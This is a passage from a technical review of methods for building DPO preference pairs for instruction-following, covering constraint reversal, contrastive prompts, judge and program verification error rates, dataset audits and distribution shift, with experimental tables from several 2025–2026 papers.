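| Negate | 68% | 28% | 18.9% | 75% | 37% | 17.8% |
| Substitute | 68% | 28% | 20.5% | 76% | 39% | 19.1% |

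Dropping came first on every measure. For Llama, its lead on CFBench may be smaller than it looks, because the paper's main results are a few points lower. The Qwen results are more consistent, and negation barely improved Qwen's CFBench scores over those of the untrained model.

Huang and colleagues attribute the weaker results to rejected responses that strayed too far from the original instruction. This is plausible because models often forget constraints, so training against that mistake improves what the model would actually write. A model seldom does the opposite of what a user asks, so it has less to gain from learning to avoid that. Deliberately bad answers also made weaker training data in the experiments on judges and in those on IOPO.

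RPO also negates instructions, but it uses the negated versions only in the training prompt. In MuSC's negation test, the model is given "do not end with a question" and writes a reply that follows it, which becomes the rejected response under the original prompt. In RPO, both replies are ordinary attempts at the original instruction, and no model writes a reply to the negated one. Any unnatural text in RPO's data is therefore in the prompt rather than the response, and MuSC's result does not contradict RPO's.

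CRPL's ablation is harder to reconcile with MuSC's, since CRPL also uses answers to disjoint edits as rejected responses. One possible reason for the difference is that CRPL edits only constraints that a program can check. A 250-word reply can be as well written as a 150-word one, whereas a reply to "avoid a professional tone" may be worse in many ways. Another is that CRPL, unlike MuSC, also uses the disjoint instruction as a training prompt with its own chosen response. Neither paper tests these explanations.

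### How far apart the two responses should be

Huang and colleagues, who developed RPO, also tested whether a larger gap between the two responses makes better training data. They trained Llama-3.1 8B on 5,000 pairs at each of three gap sizes. The table shows the average of their three SysBench scores and the average of their three scores on Multi-IF, a test with three-turn conversations.

| Gap | SysBench | Multi-IF |
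|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.4 | 67.0 |
| 2 | 65.8 | 67.5 |
| 3 or more | 65.7 | 68.9 |

A gap of 1 was worst on both tests, but a gap of 3 or more beat a gap of 2 only on Multi-IF. In another experiment, 5,000 pairs drawn from the full RPO dataset averaged 66.2 on SysBench, so there was no sign that selecting only large gaps helped on that test.

Huang and colleagues suggest that larger gaps protect against mistakes by the judge. To estimate roughly how much, suppose a model satisfies each constraint 72% of the time and a judge gets 5% of verdicts wrong, all independently. Two responses truly agree on a constraint about 60% of the time, and in 9.5% of those cases the judge reports a false difference. About 13% of all reported differences are therefore false, so a pair with a reported gap of 1 has a 13% chance that its only difference is false. The chance that all the reported differences are false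 drops to about 2% with a gap of 2 and about 0.2% with a gap of 3. Most of the protection comes from the second difference, which fits the SysBench scores.

A larger gap also gives the model more differences to learn from in each pair. With 5,000 pairs, a gap of 1 gives 5,000 differences, and a gap of 3 or more gives at least 15,000. The experiment held the number of pairs constant but not the number of differences, so it does not show that one pair with three differences is better than three pairs with one difference each.

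Judge errors cannot be the whole explanation, because larger differences also helped when programs checked the responses. In *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following*, Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2025) generated 48,000 prompts, each with four to six constraints from a list of 23 that a program can verify. They sampled 64 responses to each prompt from Llama-3.1 8B Instruct and selected pairs by the number of constraints each response satisfied, without editing prompts to fit responses. The table shows results for training prompts with four constraints. Every run used DPO and the same number of pairs.

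| Constraints satisfied: chosen, rejected | Difference | IFEval | New test prompts with four constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1 | 3 | 79.2% | 37.5% |
| 4, 2 | 2 | 77.4% | 37.7% |
| 4, 3 | 1 | 74.1% | 33.4% |
| 3, 0 | 3 | 79.0% | 39.5% |
| 3, 1 | 2 | 78.7% | 38.5% |
| 3, 2 | 1 | 74.6% | 33.6% |
| No training | | 71.7% | 27.8% |

A score difference of 1 was clearly the least useful, and going from 2 to 3 helped less than going from 1 to 2. Whether the chosen response was perfect hardly mattered. In some pairs in the last trained row, the rejected response satisfies the one constraint that the chosen response broke, so the pair teaches that constraint backwards. If failures fell at random, half of the row's pairs would do this. Yet the row did as well as the one with scores of 4 and 3, where no pair can teach a constraint backwards.

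This result suggests that perfect chosen responses have little value of their own. If so, RPO's reversal probably helps mainly by increasing the difference in totals, which it raises from 1 to 5 in the six-constraint example.

### Small differences and mixed data

Small differences are more useful when the responses are otherwise alike. Kim and colleagues also built pairs by tree search, in which a model writes part of a response and then continues it in several ways. The shared opening adds the same amount to both log ratios and cancels in the DPO loss, so training depends only on the parts that differ. In a separate set of runs with scores of 4 and 3, these pairs reached 79.6% on IFEval, compared with 76.7% for independently sampled pairs. With scores of 4 and 1, the two methods performed almost equally. The researchers did not think the gain justified the extra complexity in ordinary settings.

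They also replaced some high-contrast pairs with lower-contrast ones while keeping the dataset the same size. IFEval accuracy rose from 78.5% to 80.0% with four-constraint prompts but slipped from 78.9% to 78.5% with five-constraint prompts. These results show only that a mixture does little harm, although the paper's abstract says it often works best.

Training on longer prompts did not give better results either, even on long test prompts. With independent samples and a difference of 2, a model trained on four-constraint prompts fully followed 14.8% of six-constraint test prompts, while one trained on six-constraint prompts fully followed 12.9%. With tree search and a difference of 3, the two did equally well. This weakens the argument that losing long instructions from a dataset is especially harmful, although a difference of 2 is a smaller share of six constraints than of four.

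*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the chosen response limits what DPO can achieve, and that once the two responses differ enough, making the rejected one worse adds little. This is compatible with the results above, because Kim and colleagues compared chosen responses that satisfied nearly all the constraints with ones that satisfied all of them. Quality also includes accuracy and good writing, which editing the prompt cannot improve.

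*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) describes a split between researchers who maximize the difference in quality and those who prefer minimal differences. It derives an ideal source of rejected responses instead. If the chosen responses are ordinary samples from the reference model, and $\pi^*$ is the model that training should produce, its condition amounts to

$$\pi_l(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi^*(y)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

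Suppose training should raise the odds of a closing question tenfold, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The odds of a closing question then need to be only about 21% lower among the rejected responses than among the chosen ones, because $10^{-0.1}$ is about 0.79. In theory, then, ordinary samples from the model should make better rejected responses than deliberate opposites. But the formula describes training that runs until the loss reaches its minimum. Developers often stop after one or two passes through the data, which may be why larger contrasts did better in the experiments.

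### How much the margin adds

Huang and colleagues tried six values of $\gamma$, which sets the size of RPO's margin, and reported these SysBench averages:

| Training | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 62.53 | 59.49 |
| RPO, $\gamma = 0$ | 65.47 | 61.56 |
| RPO, $\gamma = 0.01$ | 66.10 | 62.66 |
| RPO, $\gamma = 0.05$ | 67.12 | 63.06 |
| RPO, $\gamma = 0.10$ | 65.49 | 65.07 |
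| RPO, $\gamma = 0.15$ | 65.49 | 64.25 |
| RPO, $\gamma = 0.20$ | 65.06 | 64.79 |

Without a margin, RPO still beat DPO by 2.9 points on Llama and 2.1 on Qwen, so reversing constraints is useful by itself. The best margin added another 1.7 points for Llama and 3.5 for Qwen. Only one setting stands out for Llama, and raising $\gamma$ from 0.05 to 0.10 removed nearly all of the benefit, so part of that peak may be chance. Qwen improved with every positive $\gamma$, which is better evidence that a margin helps, but its best $\gamma$ was twice Llama's.

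### Choosing edits for a dataset

A developer can try all four kinds of edit on length limits and other constraints that a program can check, and keep the pairs that pass. Disjoint edits are a reasonable start because they give two swapped pairs. Narrowing and partial overlap can then add examples close to the limits. The right proportions are unknown, since Li and colleagues removed each kind entirely but did not vary its share.

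Tone and style constraints are harder to narrow or shift by a definite amount. If the edited instruction will generate the rejected response, dropping such a constraint is safer than negating it. If the developer already has two ordinary responses that differ in tone, they can instead put a carefully worded opposite of the constraint in the training prompt.

When a judge supplies the verdicts, pairs with a gap of at least 2 deserve priority. For constraints that models rarely satisfy, a developer may have to accept a gap of 1, and it would then be worthwhile to check the one verdict that separates the responses a second time. It makes sense to train without a margin first and then try values between 0.05 and 0.10 on instructions kept out of the final test. All of these gap and margin experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the best settings for much larger models may differ.

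## Finding out how many labels are wrong

A pair built from an edited prompt can have a wrong label because the model ignored the edit, the edit did not mean what the developer intended, or a judge misread a response. Contrasting prompts need no judge, so their labels are wrong mainly when the model ignores the added words. Reversal uses existing responses, so it doesn't matter whether the model would obey the new prompt, but the judge's verdict and the opposite instruction must both be right for every pair. Swapping responses between two instructions can produce wrong labels for any of these reasons.

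### When the model ignores the edited prompt

RLCD marks the response to the positive prompt as chosen even when it is the worse one. To estimate how often this happens, Yang and colleagues trained a separate reward model on human preferences and checked how often it agreed with the labels. They did the same for RLAIF's labels, which come from a judge.

| Task and generator | RLCD labels | RLAIF labels |
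|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, 7B | 54% | 44% |
| Helpfulness, 7B | 68% | 56% |
| Harmlessness, 30B | 60% | 46% |
| Helpfulness, 30B | 74% | 66% |

Guessing would give 50%. The reward model also makes mistakes, which pull these figures towards 50%. If it is right with probability $h$ and its errors are independent of the label errors, then labels with true accuracy $a$ agree with it at the rate

$$ha + (1-h)(1-a).$$

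If $h = 0.75$, an illustrative value, 68% agreement would mean 86% of the labels were right, and 54% agreement would mean 58% were. This correction changes the estimated error rates, but RLCD leads RLAIF with or without it.

Labels this poor can still train a model. If 54% of 40,000 labels are right, the correct ones outnumber the wrong ones by about 3,200, and random errors largely cancel. Label accuracy also predicts the trained model's performance only imperfectly. RLAIF's 7B harmlessness labels matched the reward model's preferences less than half the time, yet the same reward model scored the trained model's answers higher than the untrained model's (1.11 against 0.26), possibly because RLAIF trained on the judge's probabilities, which gave less weight to labels with probabilities near 50%.

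Yang and colleagues also tested the labels separately from the responses. They kept RLCD's pairs, had the judge relabel them, and trained a second model on the new labels. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the output of the model trained on the original, prompt-based labels.

| Task and measure | 7B generator and judge | 30B generator and judge |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness task, harmlessness | 86.0% | 54.6% |
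| Harmlessness task, helpfulness | 75.8% | 53.2% |
| Helpfulness task | 86.3% | 47.3% |
| Story outlines | 88.8% | 36.4% |

At 7B, the model was much better at writing two contrasting responses than at telling them apart afterwards. At 30B, the prompt-based labels were still slightly better on the harmlessness task but clearly worse on outlines. The 30B judge's 66% accuracy on helpfulness was measured on pairs of ordinary samples, and the judge was probably more accurate on RLCD's pairs, where the responses differ more.

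A simplified theory in the same paper explains why similar responses are hard to label. It assumes that each response has a true quality, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that the judge's estimate of each quality has an error with the same standard deviation. Given two responses to the same prompt, the judge picks the better one 75% of the time. If their qualities differ by no more than 0.2, the judge's accuracy drops to 52.8%.

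Contrasting prompts give the two responses different average qualities. If the averages are $\delta$ apart, the prompt-based label is right with probability $\Phi(\delta/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $\delta = 3$ this is about 98%. In simulations, Yang and colleagues found that the label was right for 57.4% of pairs whose qualities differ by no more than 0.2. This is higher than the judge's 52.8% because, even when two responses are close, the one from the better distribution is more likely to be the better response. If their qualities differ by $d$, the odds of this are $e^{\delta d}$ to 1, or about 1.35 to 1 when $\delta = 3$ and $d = 0.1$.

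The advantage on close pairs affects little of the data, because with $\delta = 3$ only about 1% of pairs are that close, compared with 11% when both responses come from one prompt. It also requires a strong contrast. By the same formula, prompt-based labels are more accurate than this judge's on close pairs only if $\delta$ is above roughly 1.1, which corresponds to an overall label accuracy of about 79%. All four of RLCD's measured rates are lower than that, though reward model errors could explain the gap. The theory therefore supports contrasting prompts mainly as a way to avoid close pairs. Yang and colleagues suggest using a weaker contrast with larger models, so that the examples don't become too easy.

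A developer with a decent judge can keep only the pairs where the judge agrees with the prompt-based label. If the prompt-based label is right 74% of the time, the judge is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 64% of pairs and are right on 92% of those. The real gain would be smaller because both tend to fail on close pairs. The same filter works for dropped constraints, where the rejected response may satisfy the missing constraint anyway.

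### When an edit misses the intended meaning

Huang and colleagues checked 500 reversals in RPO's data and found 89.2% of them acceptable. At that rate, if errors are independent, a prompt with three reversals has all three acceptable about 71% of the time. Given the sample size, the true rate for a single reversal could be anywhere between about 86% and 92%, so the figure for three could be between 65% and 78%.

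To allow for the model's ability, suppose it satisfies each of $k$ constraints with probability $q$, and a share $e$ of reversals are bad. The expected share of sound prompts is

$$\big(1 - (1-q)\,e\big)^k.$$

With eight constraints and $e = 0.108$, this is 78% for a model that satisfies each constraint 72% of the time and 92% for one that satisfies each 90% of the time.

Three of the reversals that Huang and colleagues rated as bad show how much the harm depends on the two responses:

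| Original constraint | Faulty opposite | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Write results in Chinese uppercase numerals | Write results in Arabic numerals | The chosen response used Arabic numerals, so it satisfies the new constraint, and a response with Chinese numerals breaks it. The pair is sound. |
| Include at least one metaphor when discussing product features | Include at least one specific description | Both responses describe the product, so the pair teaches nothing about metaphors. |
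| Encourage a user who mentions failed attempts | Criticize that user | The chosen response gave neutral advice and the rejected one gave encouragement. Both break the new constraint, so the pair teaches nothing about it. |

The first opposite is too narrow in principle, since a response could write the numbers as words, but most responses that avoid Chinese numerals will use Arabic ones. The third is worse because a reply that fails to encourage someone rarely criticizes them. Even so, the pair doesn't train the model against the constraint. That would require a rejected response that satisfies the faulty opposite and a chosen response that doesn't, as when neither encourages the user and only the rejected one is critical.

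### When the judge misreads a response

If a judge is right on 95% of constraints and its errors are independent, it gets all eight constraints of a response right 66% of the time, and all sixteen verdicts for a pair of responses right 44% of the time. For RPO, Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the judge. They had it repeat each constraint and explain its reasoning before giving a verdict, to prevent hasty answers. Their audit of 500 reversals covered the wording of the opposites but not the judge's verdicts.

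Reversal is unusually sensitive to a wrong "failed" verdict. Suppose a reply has 190 words, and the judge wrongly decides that it breaks an instruction to use fewer than 200. The edited prompt then asks for 200 words or more, and the reply becomes the chosen response for that prompt. It breaks the new instruction because it followed the original one.

Other methods handle the same mistake better:

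| Wrong verdict on the chosen response | Keeping only perfect responses | Deleting broken constraints | Reversing broken constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Failed", but the response satisfies the constraint | Discards a good response | Loses a constraint, but the pair stays valid | Adds a constraint that the response breaks |
| "Satisfied", but the response breaks the constraint | Keeps a flawed response | Leaves in a constraint that the response breaks | Leaves in a constraint that the response breaks |

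When an edited constraint is the exact opposite of the original, the chosen response satisfies it if and only if the judge's verdict was right. At 95% accuracy, 66% of chosen responses with eight constraints satisfy every constraint in their edited prompts. The effect of a wrong verdict on training depends on the rejected response. If that response really has 230 words, it satisfies the new minimum, and the pair trains the model to prefer the response that breaks it. If it has 150 words, both responses break the minimum, and the model learns nothing about length from the pair.

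### How accurately judges check single constraints

Recent tests disagree about which mistake judges make more often. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) paired 500 constraints from real conversations with 500 tasks. For each pair, a strong model wrote one answer that followed the constraint and one that broke it, and a second model did the same. Four open judges were right 91.5% to 94.9% of the time. They wrongly failed 9% to 15% of the answers meant to follow the constraint but passed less than 2% of those meant to break it.

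These conditions were fairly easy, because Canaverde and colleagues had already removed constraints on which judges often disagreed, and deliberate violations are probably more obvious than accidental ones. They also checked only some of the answers by hand, so some answers that seem to have been wrongly failed may really have broken the constraint.

*LIFT* (2026) describes a test with the opposite result. Models wrote responses to prompts whose constraints often applied to a single section, list or table, and human annotators marked 305 constraints as satisfied or broken. Judges passed almost everything when they saw the whole response, but caught more violations when they saw only the text that the constraint covered. The table compares two judges from that test with two from the SEQUOR test.

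| Judge | Test and text shown | Satisfied constraints wrongly failed | Broken constraints wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120B | Canaverde and colleagues, whole answer | 11.5% | 0.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | Canaverde and colleagues, whole answer | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | *LIFT*, whole response | 1% | 87% |
| Gemma-4-31B | *LIFT*, relevant part | 3% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | *LIFT*, whole response | 10% | 95% |
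| Qwen2.5-32B | *LIFT*, relevant part | 42% | 37% |

*LIFT* reports that narrowing the text helps more than changing the judge, on a score that weights satisfied and broken constraints equally. That score can mislead for reversal, because each wrong fail would reverse a constraint that the response had satisfied. Narrowing the text made Qwen2.5-32B much better at finding violations, but it also raised its rate of wrong fails from 10% to 42%.

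A low rate of wrong fails can still spoil many reversals, because most constraints are satisfied to begin with. Let $f$ be the share of satisfied constraints that the judge fails and $m$ the share of broken ones that it passes. The share of reversals that should not have happened is

$$\frac{q f}{q f + (1-q)(1-m)}.$$

With GPT-oss-120B's rates, 23% of reversals are mistakes for a model that satisfies 72% of constraints, and 51% are mistakes for a model that satisfies 90%. Stronger models need fewer reversals, but a larger share of those reversals will be mistakes unless the judge also improves. We can't tell from RPO's lead over DPO how much damage these mistakes do, since both methods relied on the same kind of judge.

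Judges also mislabel many constraints in tests with harder cases. For *MCJudgeBench*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) had people mark 653 constraints as satisfied, partly satisfied or broken. The judges, which included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched 77% to 86% of these labels. A judge that always answered "satisfied" would have matched 85%. Most judges marked partly satisfied constraints as satisfied more often than as partly satisfied. Reversal doesn't handle such cases well, because a response that partly satisfies a constraint may also partly satisfy its opposite.

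Verdicts also changed when the same judge repeated the task. Over five runs with some randomness, Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended reasoning changed its verdict on 3% of constraints, GPT-5.2 on 9% to 15%, and a small Llama model on 35%. People were more consistent in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), where two experts had an agreement score of 0.94 on 250 responses, compared with 0.82 between the judge and a human.

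*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026; not the RLCSD team) collected 3,486 yes-or-no verdicts on which judges had disagreed. GPT-4o's accuracy, averaged across satisfied and broken criteria, was 84% on the easier cases but only 56% on the hard ones. OpenAI's o3 scored 85% on the hard cases, but it had helped set their reference answers. In a smaller set labelled by people, four judges were 96.6% accurate when they all agreed, but a majority vote was only 69.5% accurate when they disagreed.

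Disagreement between judges is a useful warning that a label may be wrong. A developer can ask a second judge about every "failed" verdict and reverse the constraint only if both judges agree that the response failed it. When they disagree, deleting the constraint is safer than reversing it, because the chosen response cannot break a constraint that is no longer in the prompt.

*IF-CRITIC* (Wen, Niu et al., 2025) combined several such checks to clean a judge's training data. Two other models reviewed each explanation and verdict, and the researchers discarded the 11.3% that either model rejected. Python scripts measured lengths, which language models often miscount. The researchers took a majority vote over several verdicts and dropped any constraint with less than 75% agreement. In a manual check of 353 constraints, 96% of the remaining verdicts were right. At that rate, all eight verdicts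 for a response would be right only 72% of the time.

### Replacing the judge with a program

Li and colleagues compared three ways to verify responses in CRPL for constraints that a program can check. A model wrote one short program per constraint, wrote one program for the whole instruction, or judged the response directly. They used each method to check a model's responses to 108 IFEval prompts. By the official IFEval check, 81 of the responses satisfied every constraint and 27 did not.

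| Method | Good responses wrongly failed | Flawed responses wrongly passed | Instructions followed after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program per constraint | 15 of 81 | 0 of 27 | 85.4% |
| One program per instruction | 34 of 81 | 0 of 27 | 84.0% |
| Model as judge | 29 of 81 | 4 of 27 | 80.8% |

Separate programs made fewer than half as many mistakes as either alternative. Models trained on pairs from the two kinds of program differed by 1.4 points, which is too small a gap to mean much with 108 test prompts. The model trained on the judge's pairs scored 4.6 points below the one trained on pairs from separate programs. The paper doesn't explain why 85.4% is lower than the 90.7% that CRPL reached in its main experiment.

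The program passed no flawed responses, which protects the chosen side of each pair but not the rejected side. CRPL rejects a response under the original prompt if it satisfies only the edited prompt. If the program wrongly fails that response on the original, CRPL rejects a good answer. With 15 errors in 81, this could happen fairly often.

Li and colleagues accepted a program if it ran without errors and passed more than 80% of six test cases (at least five). A model wrote the test cases too. For a limit of fewer than 200 words, a program that wrongly accepts exactly 200 would pass all six unless one had exactly that length. Requiring all six to pass, with at least one case on each side of the limit, would take little extra work. Another check is to run the programs for a constraint and its exact opposite on the same responses.

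### Auditing a dataset by hand

These published error rates don't apply directly to a new dataset, because the model, judge and constraints will differ. A developer can estimate a new dataset's own error rate by checking 200 finished pairs.

1. Draw the pairs at random after all filtering. Record how many edits each prompt has and which route produced it.
2. Show two people the training prompt and both responses in random order. Hide the label and the judge's verdicts.
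3. Have each person mark every constraint as satisfied, broken or unclear for each response. Use programs for word counts and other measurable limits. The two people then discuss any differences.
4. Work out the label from their marks. Count a pair as wrong if the chosen response does worse on any constraint. Count pairs with no difference separately, since they waste training without teaching anything backwards.
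5. Trace each wrong pair to its cause. Check the judge's verdicts on the original constraints first, then the wording of the edit. If both are right, look at whether the model followed the prompt that produced each response.
6. Fix the most common cause, rebuild the data and audit a new random sample.

The second rater matters because a single rater's mistakes also add up. Someone who gets 1% of marks wrong will make at least one mistake on 15% of pairs with eight constraints, which could exceed the error rate the audit is supposed to measure.

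If 20 of the 200 pairs are wrong, the estimated error rate is 10%. For an observed rate $p$ and $n$ pairs, the approximate 95% interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which here is about 4 points either way, or roughly 6% to 14%. Halving that uncertainty takes 800 pairs. The estimate is much less precise for small groups. If only 20 of the pairs have four or more reversals, a 10% error rate among them is uncertain by about 13 points, so a developer who suspects those prompts should draw an extra sample from them and report it separately.

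## Keeping the training prompts and responses close to real use

A preference pair can have the right label and still be poor training data. The prompt may be one that no user would write, or the rejected response may be one that the model would almost never produce. In both cases there is distribution shift, a difference between the prompts and responses in training and those in use. Reversal mainly shifts the prompts, because its responses are ordinary samples. Contrasting prompts and dropped constraints mainly shift the responses, because training uses the original prompt.

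### Requests that few people would make

Some reversed constraints are ordinary requests, such as a minimum length in place of a maximum, but others are strange. For example, one constraint in Huang and colleagues' RPO paper is to clarify the topic before answering, so that users understand the rating criteria. The reversed version is to keep the topic vague so that users do not understand the criteria.

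Bans cause a similar problem. A permission can't serve as the opposite of a ban, so Huang and colleagues tell the model that writes the opposites to turn a ban on mentioning Van Gogh into "must mention Van Gogh". The label is correct, but few people want an assistant that mentions Van Gogh in every reply.

RPO rests on the idea that "learning a constraint has no fundamental difference with learning its opposite". This is plausible for a word limit, since a model has to control length to obey either the limit or its opposite. It is less plausible for clarity, because a model can be vague without understanding the topic. Practice at being vague on request may therefore do little to improve its explanations.

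The unedited prompts in RPO's data were not typical user requests either. Huang and colleagues collected short descriptions of real custom chatbots, then used GPT-4o-mini to expand each one into a profile with 6 to 12 constraints and to simulate the users. Comparing edited and unedited prompts would therefore miss part of the shift away from real use.

### Constraints that appear only in reverse

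In the four-constraint parcel example, both replies contained emoji, so both edited prompts asked for emoji and neither included the shop's actual rule. The same thing happens to any constraint that both responses break. If a model satisfies a constraint with probability $q$ and the two responses are independent, the possibilities are:

| Outcome | Probability | Form in the two edited prompts | $q$ = 72% | $q$ = 10% |
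|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both satisfy it | $q^2$ | Original in both | 52% | 1% |
| Only one satisfies it | $2q(1-q)$ | Original in one, reversed in the other | 40% | 18% |
| Both break it | $(1-q)^2$ | Reversed in both | 8% | 81% |

On average, a constraint keeps its original form in a share $q$ of the edited prompts. The constraints that are hardest for a model therefore appear least often in training as users would write them.

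This costs the model practice but doesn't teach it anything backwards, since the pair favours neither reply on that point.

If a model satisfies a constraint 10% of the time, five independent samples will all fail it 59% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, since models tend to repeat their failures. When all five fail, no pair built from them can train the constraint as written, so the developer needs a response from elsewhere, such as a corrected version of a failed one. If one of the five satisfies the constraint, four of the ten possible pairs include that response, and each of the four gives one training prompt with the constraint in its original form. A developer who doesn't use all ten pairs should keep these four.

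### Responses written for another prompt

A response generated under one prompt may be unlikely under another. For MuSC, Huang and colleagues required the rejected response to be something the model could plausibly write, which is one reason they dropped constraints.

Using different prompts for the two responses can also leave a giveaway, a feature such as length or tone that marks the chosen response regardless of what the instruction asks for. An unusual source of giveaways appears in RLCD, where Yang and colleagues sharpened the contrast by putting the opposite description on the assistant's earlier turns. A model asked for a helpful reply was therefore given a conversation in which the assistant's earlier turns were labeled unhelpful. The training prompt omits these labels, but the reply may still break abruptly with the earlier turns.

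The lengths of the trained models' outputs suggest that RLCD's pairs contained a cue to which response was preferred. The table shows average output lengths in tokens for models trained on data from the 7B generator.

| Task | Starting model | Context distillation | RLAIF | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 79 | 34 | 35 | 118 |
| Story outlines | 159 | 81 | 55 | 116 |
| Harmlessness | 68 | 27 | 42 | 67 |

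These figures measure the models' outputs, not the training pairs. But the context distillation model learned to imitate the chosen responses, so its average of 34 tokens on the helpfulness task suggests that those responses were short. RLCD's model wrote more than three times as much. A likely explanation is that the chosen responses were somewhat longer than the rejected ones, the preference model learned to reward length, and reinforcement learning then made responses much longer than those in the pairs typically were. Yang and colleagues suggest instead that longer answers are often more helpful, and both explanations could be partly right.

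Varied training pairs can still produce a repetitive model. In a sample of RLCD's harmlessness pairs, 95% of three-word sequences were unique, about the same as in RLAIF's pairs. After training, 66% were unique in the RLCD model's outputs, because the model kept refusing in similar words. With pairs from the 30B generator, the figure after training was 91%.

### How DPO can make both responses less likely

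The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log ratios. In the earlier numerical example, the chosen response became about 7 times more likely and the rejected one about 20 times less likely, and the loss fell to 0.47. The loss would also be 0.47 if the chosen response became 7 times *less* likely and the rejected one about 1,100 times less likely. The lost probability would go to other responses, which may be worse than either.

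DPO pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down, but both pushes act on the same weights. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log probabilities, meaning the directions in which changing the weights raises each one fastest. A small training step moves the weights in the direction $g_w - g_l$. With $\eta$ for the size of the step, the log probabilities change by about

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w \mid x) \approx \eta\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l \mid x) \approx \eta\,\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big).$$

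The difference between these changes is $\eta\,\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative, so the step never lowers the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's. But if $g_w \cdot g_l$ is larger than $\|g_w\|^2$, both probabilities fall. For example, if $\|g_w\|^2 = 1$, $\|g_l\|^2 = 9$ and $g_w \cdot g_l = 1.5$, the chosen response changes by $-0.5\eta$ and the rejected one by $-7.5\eta$.

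This happens when the gradients for the chosen and rejected responses point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient is larger. Words to which the model assigns low probability tend to produce large gradients, so a rejected response written for an unusual prompt makes the problem more likely.

Huang and colleagues plotted the difference between the chosen and rejected rewards during training, and it grew faster with RPO than with DPO. That shows better separation, but the difference can also grow while the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fall. A developer can detect this by tracking the average log probability of the chosen responses separately. If it drops steadily, adding a small multiple of $-\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ to the loss will counteract this, although it also makes the model imitate the chosen responses more closely, including their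 flaws.

### Responses from the model itself and from elsewhere

Results from 2025 and 2026 do not support a simple rule about whether to train a model only on responses it wrote itself. Li and colleagues ran CRPL with responses from DeepSeek V3.1 and with responses sampled anew in each round from the model in training. The table shows results for training prompts from IFEval. The mean covers all eight scores in the paper.

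| Model and measure | No training | DeepSeek's responses | The model's own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, mean | 52.8 | 62.4 | 57.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, FollowBench instructions followed | 50.9% | 55.4% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, mean | 55.3 | 64.6 | 59.3 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, FollowBench instructions followed | 51.5% | 55.1% | 52.5% |

DeepSeek's responses worked better for both models, but DeepSeek is also a much stronger model, and the two versions used different training procedures. The comparison shows that good responses from elsewhere can outweigh any harm from the shift, though the shift may still be harmful.

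As a baseline, Li and colleagues used ordinary rejection sampling, taking the chosen responses from DeepSeek and the rejected ones from the model in training. DPO on these pairs lowered the share of FollowBench instructions that Qwen followed from 50.9% to 46.2%, and Llama's share from 51.5% to 46.8%. A model can lower its loss on such pairs by learning to sound like DeepSeek, whatever the instruction requires. CRPL avoids this because both of its responses come from the same model. The two methods differ in other ways too, so this shortcut may not explain the whole drop.

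Training a model on its own responses does not guarantee improvement either. SPAR, an earlier method in which a model corrects its own failed responses, lowered Qwen's FollowBench score to 29.6%.

RPO may be another example of successful training on another model's responses. Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1 8B, a 70B Llama model and two Qwen models, but they name only Llama-3.1 8B as the source of the responses in their pairs, so the other three may have trained on its responses. Those three gained 9 to 14 points on SysBench, compared with 15 for Llama-3.1 8B.

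Supervised fine-tuning on another model's responses did more harm. In the same study, training on GPT-4o-mini's responses lowered Llama-3.1 8B's average on Multi-IF from 66.6 to 63.2 and Qwen2.5 7B's from 63.2 to 60.0. Such fine-tuning teaches the model to copy everything in a response, whereas training on a preference pair cancels much of what the two responses share. Responses from another model are therefore probably safest when both sides of a pair come from the same source.

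### Did general abilities suffer?

If odd prompts or responses damaged a model broadly, its scores on unrelated tests should fall. Huang and colleagues tested RPO on AlignBench (general questions in Chinese, which a judge scores out of 10), GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval (programming). One of their baselines, KTO, learns from single responses labelled good or bad. They edited KTO's prompts too, but only by deleting constraints that a good response broke or that a bad response satisfied.

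| Training | 8B: AlignBench | 8B: GSM8K | 8B: HumanEval | 70B: AlignBench | 70B: GSM8K | 70B: HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.34 | 87.5% | 68.3% | 6.15 | 94.9% | 81.7% |
| DPO, original prompts | 5.18 | 84.3% | 67.1% | 5.92 | 95.5% | 79.9% |
| KTO, deleted constraints | 5.37 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 6.37 | 95.2% | 80.5% |
| RPO, reversed constraints | 5.31 | 88.1% | 68.2% | 6.23 | 95.6% | 79.9% |

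RPO's scores stayed close to the untrained models' scores. Its largest drop, on HumanEval at 70B, was three of the test's 164 problems. The only sizeable drop on GSM8K came from DPO with unedited prompts, so reversed prompts did no more harm to general abilities than the originals. KTO did slightly better than RPO on AlignBench, which would fit the idea that deletion leaves more natural prompts, but KTO also uses a different loss function.

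GSM8K and HumanEval would detect a broad loss of ability but not a new habit of writing vaguely or adding emoji. Multi-IF is more informative because its prompts contain constraints and another team wrote them. RPO raised the average Multi-IF score by 2.6 points for Llama-3.1 8B and 3.1 for Qwen2.5 7B, while ordinary DPO left both almost unchanged. Training on reversed constraints evidently helped the models follow normal ones.

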